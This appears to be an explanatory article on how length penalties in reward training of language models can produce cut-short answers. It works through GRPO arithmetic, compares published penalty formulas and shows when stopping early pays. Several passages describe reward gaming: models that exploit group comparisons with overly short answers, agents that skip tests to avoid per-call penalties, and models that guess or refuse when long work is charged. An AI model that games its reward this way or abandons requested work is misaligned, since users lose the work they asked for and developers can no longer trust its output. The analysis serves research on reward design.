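# Length penalties and cut-short answers in reward-trained assistants

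## Why assistants are charged for length, and what can make an answer short

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short run of characters, often a whole word and sometimes part of one, and generating each token takes some computing. Developers train these assistants partly by reward. A program or a second model scores sample answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A length penalty is any part of the reward that lowers the score of longer outputs. It may be a small deduction that grows with every token, or a hard limit beyond which an answer gets no reward. Such penalties save money and time, but they can also teach an assistant to leave work undone. Someone who sees only the short answer often cannot tell whether a penalty caused this.

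Suppose a shopkeeper asks an assistant to translate 40 product descriptions from English into German. The assistant returns 12 translations and the words "and so on". At least four faults could explain the missing 28: truncation, learned avoidance, genuine difficulty and execution error.

### Four causes of a short answer

Every deployed assistant has an output cap, the number of tokens after which the system cuts off generation. This cutoff is called truncation. The context window is a larger limit that covers the prompt and the output together. OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for the company's most capable model. A job's required length is the fewest tokens in which the requested output fits, in the requested format. If each German description takes about 150 tokens, the shopkeeper's job has a required length of about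 6,000 tokens, under 5% of that maximum. But whoever builds the shop's software can set a much lower cap, and a cap of 1,800 tokens would end the output right after the twelfth description.

Truncation is the easiest of the four to check, because the software usually records it. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers who use Claude, lists the codes returned with each response. The code `max_tokens` means that the output hit the cap, `model_context_window_exceeded` that it filled the window, and `end_turn` that the model ended its own answer. Anthropic describes `end_turn` as natural completion, but an answer that trails off after 12 of 40 items would presumably carry the same code as a full set. The phrase "and so on" already counts against truncation here, since a cap cuts the text wherever the count runs out, often in the middle of a sentence. Developers can also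 ask for brevity without any cap. According to OpenAI's help centre, the verbosity setting on the GPT-5 models affects the level of detail but not the hard limits, so it is worth checking both the cap and the verbosity setting before blaming the model's training.

Learned avoidance is a trained tendency to stop or refuse when a task calls for a long output, even though the model is able to produce it and has room under the cap. It shows up as an early stop, in which the model itself ends the output before the requested work is done. In the shopkeeper's case, the model could have translated descriptions 13 to 40, but training had made a closing phrase more likely than a thirteenth translation. Some evidence suggests that a length penalty can shorten a model's outputs more than its designers intend. *DLER* (2025), a paper on training with a cut-off length, reports that the penalty biased the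 model towards short, easy prompts that it could already solve, and that without a correction to the mix of training prompts, the model tended to settle below the length it was allowed. This finding is about average length, not abandoned lists, so it makes learned avoidance plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. A model can also pick up the tendency without a penalty, from ordinary text in which people often write "and so on".

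A model may also fail because the problem is too difficult for it to solve, however many tokens it can use. On a hard proof, for example, it may try a few approaches, get nowhere and end with a short admission or a guess. Translating product descriptions is a poor example of this kind of difficulty, since a model that can translate 12 can probably translate the next 28.

In an execution error, the model has the method and keeps going, but slips somewhere in a long output. The risk grows quickly with length. If an assistant gets each description right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 12 items in a short list right 89% of the time, but all 40 in a long list only 67% of the time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about reasoning in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of training methods. They note that an early mistake can invalidate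 everything after it, and that the chance of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the length of the chain. An execution error normally produces a long answer that contains a mistake. It produces a short answer when the model loses track of where it is in the list, for instance by treating item 12 as the last.

A grader that passes or fails the catalogue as a whole gives all four cases a zero. This matters for evaluation and also for training, which uses such scores.

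### How reward training shapes an answer

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Yang and colleagues describe how these terms apply to a language model. The model is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the prompt and the text so far. Each token is one action. The model usually receives a single reward, after the last token. The reward may come from a fixed check, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is right or whether code passes its tests. For open-ended work, it often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on comparisons between pairs of answers to score the preferred kind higher.

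An answer ends when either the output reaches the maximum length or the model emits a special end-of-sequence token. This token is one of many in the model's vocabulary (about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3), and training can raise or lower its probability at any point in an answer, as it can for any other token. No separate mechanism sets the length. Yang and colleagues observe that length emerges from the policy and in turn affects training.

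A single reward means little on its own. A score of 0.3 may be poor on an easy prompt and excellent on a hard one. Many developers therefore use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares them with each other. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the resulting training signal, the group-relative advantage, as

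$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that answer more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely. The same number applies to every token in the answer, including the one that ended it.

If the reward is the share of the 40 descriptions translated correctly, four sampled answers to the shopkeeper's request might earn 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are about +1.13, +0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. Training pushes the model away from the third answer, which stopped after 12 descriptions, so this reward alone gives no incentive to stop early.

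If all four answers to an easy question are right and there is no length penalty, every reward is 1, no answer scores above the mean, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Suppose a small length penalty changes the rewards to 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92, from the shortest answer to the longest. The standard deviation is now only about 0.022, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This is a stronger push than in the translation case, and it depends entirely on length. The arithmetic is identical if all four answers are wrong and the same penalty applies, so training then favours the shortest wrong answer. Li and colleagues prove more generally that when a developer simply adds a length term to the reward, that term enters the advantage with a fixed weight, even where the task reward hardly differs between answers. They argue that this makes extreme brevity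 an attractive shortcut.

### Why developers charge for length anyway

The most obvious reason to penalize length is cost. For the model mentioned above, OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. At that rate, the full set of 40 translations costs about 24 cents and the set of 12 about 7 cents. These are customer prices, not OpenAI's own costs, but they give an idea of the sums involved once an assistant handles millions of requests.

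Longer answers also make users wait longer, because the model generates tokens one after another. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of ways to shorten model reasoning, call response time the essential goal in real applications. They add that it depends heavily on hardware, software and model size, so most studies report token counts instead. Savings in tokens don't always match savings in time exactly.

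Much of the length is also waste. Models that reason at length before answering do so even on trivial questions, which researchers call overthinking. Zhu and Li cite work which found that the first attempt within a chain of reasoning usually contains the correct answer, and that further attempts and double-checks add little accuracy. They also report that the best length varies by task, so a cut that removes waste from an easy question can remove necessary steps from a hard one.

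Reward training can itself make answers longer than they need to be, which Li and colleagues call length inflation. They distinguish two sources of it. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, and the policy learns to exploit that. When a fixed check does the scoring instead, the model generates very long reasoning for a marginally better chance of being right. A length penalty can therefore cut padding that only raises a reward model's score without making answers worse, but cutting the extra reasoning loses a little accuracy.

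And often the user just wants a short answer. In the October version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its assistants should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that redundant text wastes users' time and developers' money. But it also says that the assistant should take on laborious tasks without complaint and should prefer a complete, usable product to a partial one. In one example, a user asks for a list of every week between two dates about five months apart, and OpenAI marks it as a violation when the assistant gives the number of weeks instead of the list.

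In another example, a user wants every variable in a long code file renamed, but the result won't fit within the output cap of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI's preferred reply explains the limit, does the first part and offers to continue. OpenAI marks three other replies as violations: running out of tokens mid-message, refusing because the output is too long, and abridging the file. To make the preferred reply possible, OpenAI tells the model about the cap whenever a developer changes it from the default. The stated limit is the token allowance given in the prompt, and it may differ from the actual cap.

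By this standard, a short answer is a fault only when requested work is missing. Twelve translations would have been fine if the shopkeeper had asked for a sample, and acceptable as a first instalment if the cap had been tight and the assistant had said so. A penalty that counts tokens cannot distinguish these cases. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that proposes search queries, notes that a short output may be concise because the user's intent is obvious or may be a guess that ignores the input, and that a long one may be redundant or may contain a step the task requires. It concludes that length cannot serve as a reward independent of the task.

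### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

Many current assistants generate reasoning tokens, which are the model's working before or between parts of its reply, and answer tokens, which make up the reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide explains that developers cannot see the raw reasoning tokens, although these take up space in the context window and OpenAI bills them as output. A problem may need from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens, leaving 162 for the visible answer.

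The output cap covers both reasoning and visible text, which can make truncation hard to recognise. If the shop's software sets a cap of 8,000 tokens, the 6,000-token translation appears to fit. But if the model first spends 3,000 tokens on reasoning, only 5,000 remain, enough for about 33 descriptions. The reasoning can even use up the whole cap, leaving the user with no visible text. OpenAI advises developers who are starting to work with these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together.

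A length penalty can likewise apply to the reasoning, the answer, or the total. Penalising the reasoning risks wrong answers, because the model may drop steps it needed, while penalising the answer risks incomplete ones. A penalty on the total falls mostly on whichever part is longer. For a maths problem, that is usually the reasoning, some of which the model can spare. For the shopkeeper's catalogue, it is the answer, which the model cannot shorten much without leaving out descriptions.

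Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, show why a developer might treat the reasoning and the answer separately. They trained models on open-ended requests with a reward model as the judge, and found that the answers kept getting longer while the reasoning did not. So they added two length penalties. One began once the answer exceeded the reasoning by more than 512 tokens, so the model could avoid it by either reasoning more or answering less. The other depended only on the answer's length, starting at 1,024 tokens and reaching its maximum above 4,096. The design makes sense for discouraging padded chat replies, but a complete 6,000-token translation with little reasoning before it would receive the maximum of both penalties.

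## Choosing how length enters the reward

How much reward a complete 6,000-token translation loses to a length penalty depends on the formula. Most published formulas come from training on maths problems, so the example here is one maths problem with three sampled answers: a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens, a correct one of 8,000 and a correct one of 18,432. In the formulas below, $R$ is the reward, $L$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if wrong. With no length penalty, the three answers earn 0, 1 and 1.

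### Limits on length

The simplest design stops generation at a limit $M$ and scores whatever the model has written by then:

$$R = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } L \le M \\ 0 & \text{if } L > M \end{cases}$$

An answer that exceeds the token limit is cut off before the final line the checker needs, so it earns no reward, even if the next few tokens would have contained the right result. Below the limit, length carries no penalty, so with a limit of 16,384 tokens, a correct answer of 16,000 tokens earns as much as one of 500.

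Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used this rule to shorten the output of models that already reasoned at length. They set limits of 4,000, 3,000 or 2,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and stated the limit in the prompt. In some runs they tightened the limit in stages. With three stages, the average output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574 across four maths benchmarks, while its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. The average output of QwQ-32B, a larger model, fell from 8,763 tokens to 4,494, and its accuracy dropped by about three points.

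The trained models still wrote long answers to hard problems. When Hou and colleagues tested them with a 32,768-token limit, a version of QwQ-32B trained under a 2,000-token limit averaged 8,232 tokens on the AIME, an American maths competition for strong school students. So a tight cutoff in training doesn't necessarily stop a model from writing long answers later, at least in maths.

One objection to the cutoff is that it treats a long correct answer exactly like a wrong one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, avoid this by setting the cap well above the target length and adding a bonus of 0.5 for correct answers within the target. A long correct answer then misses the bonus but keeps its basic reward. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) instead scores a correct answer 1, a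 wrong one 0 and an overlong one −1, so a quick wrong guess scores higher than a careful attempt that exceeds the limit.

Masking leaves truncated answers out of the training update. In terms of the group-relative advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = 0 \quad \text{if } L_i > M$$

and the update makes the tokens of that answer neither more nor less likely. Masking therefore charges nothing for length. The argument for it in *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is that a punishment for truncation adds noise, because it can fall on sound reasoning that merely took too long.

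*DAPO* also introduced a gentler version of the cutoff, the soft overlong punishment, which adds a buffer before the cap. With the published settings the buffer runs from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens:

$$R = c + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \text{if } L > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

The long sample answer, at 18,432 tokens, is 2,048 tokens into the buffer. Dividing 2,048 by 4,096 gives a penalty of 0.5, so the answer's reward is 0.5 instead of 1. In *DAPO*, a wrong answer scores −1, not 0, and the penalty applies to wrong answers too, so a wrong answer of 18,432 tokens would score −1.5.

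*DAPO*'s tests give some support to both ideas. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO, which punished truncated answers, scored 30% on the 2024 AIME. Masking those answers raised the score to 36%. A further change unrelated to length brought it to 38%, and the soft overlong punishment then raised it to 41%. The exam has 30 problems, so six points is about two problems. Each score averages 32 attempts at the exam, which evens out luck in sampling but not differences between training runs. Because the changes were cumulative, the last three points are what the soft punishment added on top of masking, and they don't show which of the two works better.

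A fixed buffer suits tasks whose answers are similar in length. *Read Before You Use* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, instead scales the buffer to the length of a reference answer. The penalty starts when the model's answer has twice as many words as the reference and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at four times as many. If the reference for the shopkeeper's catalogue translated all 40 descriptions, a complete translation would be well below the length at which the penalty starts.

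### A price per token

A linear charge takes the same amount for every token of every answer, right or wrong:

$$R = c - \gamma L$$

With $\gamma = 0.00002$, every thousand tokens lower the reward by 0.02. The wrong answer gets −0.04, the medium one 0.84 and the long one 0.63. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts a function of length from the original reward in this way, and recommends a small coefficient so that the penalty doesn't disturb the reward too much. How small it should be depends on the longest answer the developer wants to keep. If $\gamma$ were five times as large, the long correct answer would get −0.84, well below the wrong answer's −0.20.

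Many developers charge only correct answers:

$$R = c\,(1 - \gamma L)$$

The two correct answers earn 0.84 and 0.63, as before, but every wrong answer now earns 0, so shortening it doesn't raise its score. The developer still has to choose $\gamma$ carefully, because once $\gamma L$ exceeds 1 a correct answer earns less than a wrong one, unless the reward has a floor.

### Charges relative to other answers

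Penalizing length at a fixed rate lowers the reward more on problems that need more work. *ERR+* (2026) makes this objection to absolute penalties and instead compares each answer's length with the mean length of the others sampled for the same prompt, which it uses as a rough measure of difficulty.

An early and much-cited version comes from *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It places each answer on a scale between the shortest and the longest in the group:

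$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives its ordinary reward plus $\lambda_i$ times a weight. A wrong answer receives the $\lambda_i$ term only if it is negative, so a short wrong answer gains nothing and a long one loses reward. If the three sample answers form the group and the weight is 1, the short wrong answer stays at 0, the medium one receives 1.13 and the long one receives 0.50. The Kimi team found that the penalty could slow early training, so they began without it and switched it on later.

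One very long answer can distort this scale. In a group with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 20,000 tokens, the first three receive almost the same score (0.50, 0.45 and 0.39). To deal with such outliers, *ERR+* replaces the straight line with a curve that flattens at both ends. The curve helps only a little in this example, because the outlier also inflates the average and spread used to calculate it.

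Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, charge correct answers only, and compare them only with other correct answers:

$$R = c\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{sd}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the correct answers to the same prompt. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, whatever its length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests the same formula with values of $\alpha$ up to 1.0. At 1.0, an unusually long correct answer gets hardly more reward than a wrong one.

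In the example, the two correct answers are one standard deviation below and above their mean length. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the shorter answer gets a reward of 0.95 and the longer one gets 0.85. Lengths of 8,000 and 8,100 tokens would give the same two rewards, because the formula measures distance from the mean in standard deviations rather than tokens.

Arora and Zanette trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, at five values of $\alpha$. Their results date from early 2025. For the larger model, average output length and accuracy on three sets of maths problems were:

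| Training | GSM8K (school level) | MATH500 (harder) | AIME 2024 (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,626 tokens, 92.6% | 4,044 tokens, 93.3% | 13,173 tokens, 55.7% |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 1,346 tokens, 93.6% | 3,340 tokens, 92.7% | 11,725 tokens, 53.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 943 tokens, 92.7% | 3,259 tokens, 92.3% | 10,768 tokens, 56.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 813 tokens, 91.7% | 2,824 tokens, 92.1% | 10,893 tokens, 51.3% |
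| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 249 tokens, 88.9% | 1,978 tokens, 88.3% | 9,209 tokens, 53.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 106 tokens, 82.3% | 1,719 tokens, 83.3% | 9,832 tokens, 51.3% |

The fair baseline is the model trained the same way but without the penalty ($\alpha = 0$), since that training already shortened the answers somewhat. Compared with it, the strongest penalty cut tokens by 92% on the school problems, 49% on MATH500 and 16% on the AIME, and accuracy fell by about 11, 9 and 2 points respectively. The AIME figures come from ten attempts at 30 problems, so a gap of two or three points means little. The smaller model lost more accuracy, dropping from 85.3% to 73.0% on MATH500 while its output halved.

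Performance dropped most on the easiest problems, which is perhaps surprising. Liu and colleagues describe something similar. When they trained with this reward, accuracy on the training problems fell at first while total reward rose. They conclude that models exploit comparisons within a group by writing overly short answers, particularly to simple questions.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a small length penalty into a strong push when every answer is correct, and it can also cancel out $\alpha$. Arora and Zanette calculate that for rewards spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1, the shortest answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, whether $\alpha$ is 0.4 or 0.01. In their test, this division made length and accuracy drop sharply, so they left it out. A developer who adds the penalty to a standard GRPO program would also have to change that step.

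### A target length in the prompt

All the penalties so far work without the model knowing what length the developer wants, although Hou and colleagues did state their limit. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, make the requested length part of the task. Their method, Length Controlled Policy Optimization (LCPO), adds a sentence such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each prompt and charges for any distance from the target $N$:

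$$R = c - \alpha\,|N - L|$$

This version, L1-Exact, charges answers for being too short as well as too long. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling:

$$R = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha (N - L) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

Here "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the ceiling earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and one slightly over the ceiling still earns more than a wrong answer.

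Aggarwal and Welleck drew training targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens and set $\alpha$ to 0.0003 for the exact version. At that rate, an answer that misses its target by 3,333 tokens loses one point, the same as for being wrong. The rate would be far too high for the sample answers here, because with a target of 8,000 tokens the long correct answer would lose 3.1 points. At a tenth of the rate, it would lose 0.31 and the short wrong answer would lose 0.18.

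The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model missed its length targets by an average of around 3% on maths problems and 20% to 40% on other subjects. L1-Exact scored about one percentage point below a version of the model trained without length targets, mainly because of the AIME. L1-Max matched that version.

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a company's model with both formulas, using targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The developers used the exact version for about 300 steps to teach the model to control its length, then the ceiling version for about 100 steps to cut reasoning where possible. Wide ranges may be harder to train on. Liu and colleagues found that rewards under L1-Max rose steadily with room for 4,096 tokens but fluctuated with room for 16,384.

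A developer who has reference answers can set a target length without mentioning it in the prompt. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to write like human users. In one of its settings, the penalty is zero when the output is between 0.8 and 1.1 times the length of the real user's text. Outside that range the penalty grows up to a cap, and it is heavier for short answers than for long ones. Of the designs in this section, this one would most directly discourage the shopkeeper's 12 translations, which are about 0.3 times as long as the full set. But it counts tokens rather than descriptions, so 12 translations plus 4,200 tokens of filler would avoid the penalty.

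### The three answers compared

The table uses 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one throughout, before any penalty.

| Design | Setting | Short, wrong (2,000 tokens) | Medium, correct (8,000 tokens) | Long, correct (18,432 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | limit 16,384 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Masking | limit 16,384 | 0 | 1 | left out |
| Soft overlong punishment | buffer 16,384 to 20,480 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
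| Linear charge on every answer | $\gamma = 0.00002$ | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Linear charge on correct answers | $\gamma = 0.00002$ | 0 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| *Kimi k1.5* | weight 1 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| Arora and Zanette | $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| L1-Exact | target 8,000, $\alpha = 0.00003$ | −0.18 | 1 | 0.69 |
| L1-Max | target 8,000, $\alpha = 0.00003$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Only the hard cutoff scores the long correct answer no better than the wrong one. In the other rows, how much higher the correct answer scores depends on the settings, so the table can't be used to rank the designs by severity.

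### Charges on steps, calls and items

Some training set-ups charge for length without any term that looks like a length penalty. Reinforcement learning has long used a discount factor, a number $d$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further away they are. If the only reward comes after the last of $T$ steps, its value at the start is

$$d^{\,T-1} c$$

which falls as the number of steps grows. For an agent, a model that works through a task in a series of actions, a discount of 0.99 per action leaves 0.91 of the reward after 10 actions and 0.37 after 100. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount below 1 creates an implicit preference for shorter outputs, but also that nearly all training of language models sets it to exactly 1. It is therefore a setting to check, more than a common cause of short answers. Where failure scores −1, discounting shrinks that too, so a slow failure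 costs less than a quick one.

A penalty per tool call works like the linear length penalty, but it applies to calls instead of tokens. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as searching the web or running a program's tests. If success earns a reward of 1 and a developer deducts 0.02 for each call, a coding agent that succeeds after 50 calls gets a net reward of zero. The agent can reduce the penalty by dropping unnecessary calls, but also by skipping tests that would have revealed an unfinished job.

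The unit can also be an item in a list. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) trains models to give ranked lists of possible answers, and multiplies the reward by

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - \lambda (n - 1)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of items. The purpose was to stop models from exploiting the list reward. With $\lambda = 0.3$, one of the values tested, a list of two keeps 70% of its reward and a list of five keeps none. That may be reasonable for a medical question with one right answer. Applied to a catalogue of 40 products, it would pay nothing for the complete job, and nothing for the 12-item version either.

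### What each design assumes about hard tasks

Using a hard cutoff assumes that every training task can be answered within the limit. If a task needs a longer answer, the model always gets zero reward, just as it would on a task it can't solve. Hard problems are the most likely to exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues report that over 75% of their starting model's answers to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for MATH500. Using the soft overlong punishment requires the same assumption about the start of its buffer, though a long correct answer keeps part of its reward.

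Masking depends on enough attempts finishing for the model to learn from them. It avoids penalizing a sound attempt for running long, but it gives the model no incentive to finish. It also doesn't penalize an answer that repeats one paragraph until it reaches the cap. If every attempt at a hard problem is cut off at the cap, the model learns nothing from that problem.

A linear length penalty on every answer subtracts the same reward per token on hard tasks as on easy ones, which makes sense only if the extra work justifies the same penalty on both. Penalising length only in correct answers relies on the model sometimes succeeding. Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty preserves accuracy in an idealised setting, but the proof requires that the model can produce a correct answer to every prompt. When all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, their method gives each one zero reward,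 so length has no influence.

Comparing lengths within a group assumes that the sampled answers show how long an answer needs to be. This can fail if most of them stop early. If a group has three partial translations and one complete one, the *Kimi k1.5* formula gives the complete one the full deduction because it is the longest. Arora and Zanette's version avoids this if the grader marks partial work as wrong, because it compares length only among correct answers. If the grader accepts partial work, the complete translation is again penalized for its length.

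With a target length, whoever chooses the number has to assume how long the answer needs to be. If the shopkeeper's software sets a target of 2,000 tokens when the catalogue needs 6,000, the model can meet it only by leaving out most of the descriptions.

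## Working out when a length penalty makes stopping early pay

Under a length penalty, a longer answer earns more only if the extra tokens raise the chance of success by more than they cost. Suppose a model can give a short answer of $L_1$ tokens that is right with probability $p_1$, or a longer one of $L_2$ tokens that is right with probability $p_2$. A correct answer earns 1, and every answer, right or wrong, pays a charge of $\gamma$ per token. On average the two options earn $p_1 - \gamma L_1$ and $p_2 - \gamma L_2$, so going on pays if

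$$p_2 - p_1 > \gamma\,(L_2 - L_1)$$

### A hard task and an easy one

Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and each 1,000 tokens carries a penalty of 0.05. On a hard task, a guess of 1,000 tokens is right 10% of the time and a full attempt of 12,000 tokens is right 60% of the time. Greater accuracy adds 0.50 to the full attempt's average reward, but its 11,000 extra tokens subtract 0.55, so guessing gets the higher average reward. On an easy task, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 85% of the time and one of 3,000 tokens is right 99% of the time. Here greater accuracy adds 0.14 and the extra tokens subtract 0.10, so the longer answer gets the higher average reward. The table gives the average rewards for both tasks, including those when the penalty applies only to correct answers.

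| Option | Chance of being right | Every answer charged | Only correct answers charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, 1,000 tokens | 10% | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Hard task, 12,000 tokens | 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Easy task, 1,000 tokens | 85% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Easy task, 3,000 tokens | 99% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When the length penalty applies to every answer, a full attempt at the hard task earns more reward than stopping early only if the rate is below about 0.045 per 1,000 tokens (0.50 divided by 11). For the easy task, the longer answer earns more up to a rate of 0.07. Any rate between the two therefore trains the model to cut short its work on the hard task but not on the easy one, which is the reverse of what most developers want.

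If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, the average reward becomes $p(1 - \gamma L)$. Long attempts that fail are no longer penalized, and the full attempt at the hard task now earns an average of 0.24, compared with 0.095 for the guess. The hard task's break-even penalty rate rises to about 0.07 per 1,000 tokens, slightly above the easy task's, which is now about 0.066.

*HMPO* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, gives its length reward only to correct answers, because a naive penalty encourages answers that are too short and wrong. *SHAPE* (2026) penalizes long reasoning segments and includes a proof that every correct answer still gets a higher reward than every wrong one. That ordering is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't rule out guessing, because guesses are sometimes right. With a penalty of 0.075 per 1,000 tokens on correct answers only, a correct answer of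 12,000 tokens keeps a reward of 0.10, more than any wrong answer gets. But the average reward is 0.06 for the full attempt and 0.09 for the guess.

With either penalty set at 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer longer than 20,000 tokens earns a negative reward. If a task requires more tokens than that, the model gets a higher reward by refusing immediately, even if it would certainly have completed the task correctly.

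When the length penalty applies to every answer, right or wrong, only the tokens still to come matter for the choice. A model that has written 6,000 tokens of the hard attempt is penalized for those whether it stops or not. Writing the other 6,000 would add 0.30 to the penalty, so finishing still gives a higher expected reward if it would raise the chance of success from 10% to 60%. If the attempt has gone badly and finishing would raise the chance only to 30%, stopping with a guess gives a higher expected reward. The incentive to give up is therefore strongest at the very start of an attempt that is going as expected.

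A hard cutoff can favour guessing even without a per-token penalty. Suppose the full attempt finishes within the limit 15% of the time and is then right 60% of the time. It earns 0.09 on average, less than the guess's 0.10. It has to finish at least one time in six to match the guess. If a higher limit let half the attempts finish, the full attempt would earn 0.30 on average.

### What comparison within a group changes

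These averages show which behaviour earns more, but GRPO trains on group-relative advantages. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't affect the break-even rule. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this subtraction leaves the average update unchanged as long as each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, does cause problems for the rule.

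Suppose all the answers in a group are correct and each earns $1 - \gamma L_i$. With $\bar{L}$ for their mean length and $s_L$ for the standard deviation of their lengths, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{-\gamma\,(L_i - \bar{L})}{\gamma\, s_L} = \frac{\bar{L} - L_i}{s_L}$$

The penalty rate $\gamma$ cancels, which explains the advantages of +1.34 to −1.34 in the earlier example of four correct answers. Lengths of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens give those values whether the rate is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens or a thousandth of that. Gao and colleagues note that with two samples per prompt, the division preserves only the sign of the difference, so two correct answers of 5,000 and 5,001 tokens would receive +1 and −1.

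*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards are simply right or wrong, the size of the update from a prompt equals the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of answers. This is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, and largest when half are right. With even a tiny length penalty, the groups that would have produced no update produce a full-strength update based on length. As the model improves and more of its groups become all right, length makes up a growing share of what it learns from.

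The damage this does varies. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same effect in models that recommend items, where the reward is the share of people who named an item. After the division, an item named by one person out of 40 can count as much as one named by all 40. Training diverged for one model but went normally for another, which also had a control on length. The paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

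If the length penalty applies to wrong answers too, the model also learns to give shorter wrong answers, and this effect can reinforce itself. When a model guesses at the hard task with a 10% success rate, all four answers are wrong in about 66% of its groups, and in each of those groups the shortest guess gets the highest reward. Few groups contain a long successful attempt that could counteract this. Penalizing length only in correct answers avoids the problem.

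In groups with both right and wrong answers, a strong enough length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers, three of them correct. The correct answers have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and after the penalty they receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest falls from +1 to −0.17, so training makes that correct answer less likely. *DRPO* avoids this by normalising the length reward among the correct answers only, so that training increases the probability of a long correct answer by less but never reduces it.

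That penalty is severe, since it takes away 80% of a correct answer's reward. A much milder one is enough in nearly unanimous groups. Li and colleagues, in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, point out that if 15 of 16 answers are correct, negative advantages may be unavoidable for some of the longer correct ones, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. They therefore choose the penalty's strength to meet a weaker condition, which is that an answer with the highest task reward and average length should not get a negative advantage.

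Another proposal is to centre the penalty on zero. In *Learning When to Stop* (2025), correct answers shorter than the group's average gain what the longer ones lose, so the model can raise the group's total reward only by being right more often. On average, the penalty then doesn't lower the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones. But when every answer in a group is correct, centring changes nothing if the training uses group-relative advantages, because those already subtract the group's mean. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that GRPO still trains on a reward term even when its total within the group is fixed and no change in the model can raise it.

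### Two faults and a proposed repair

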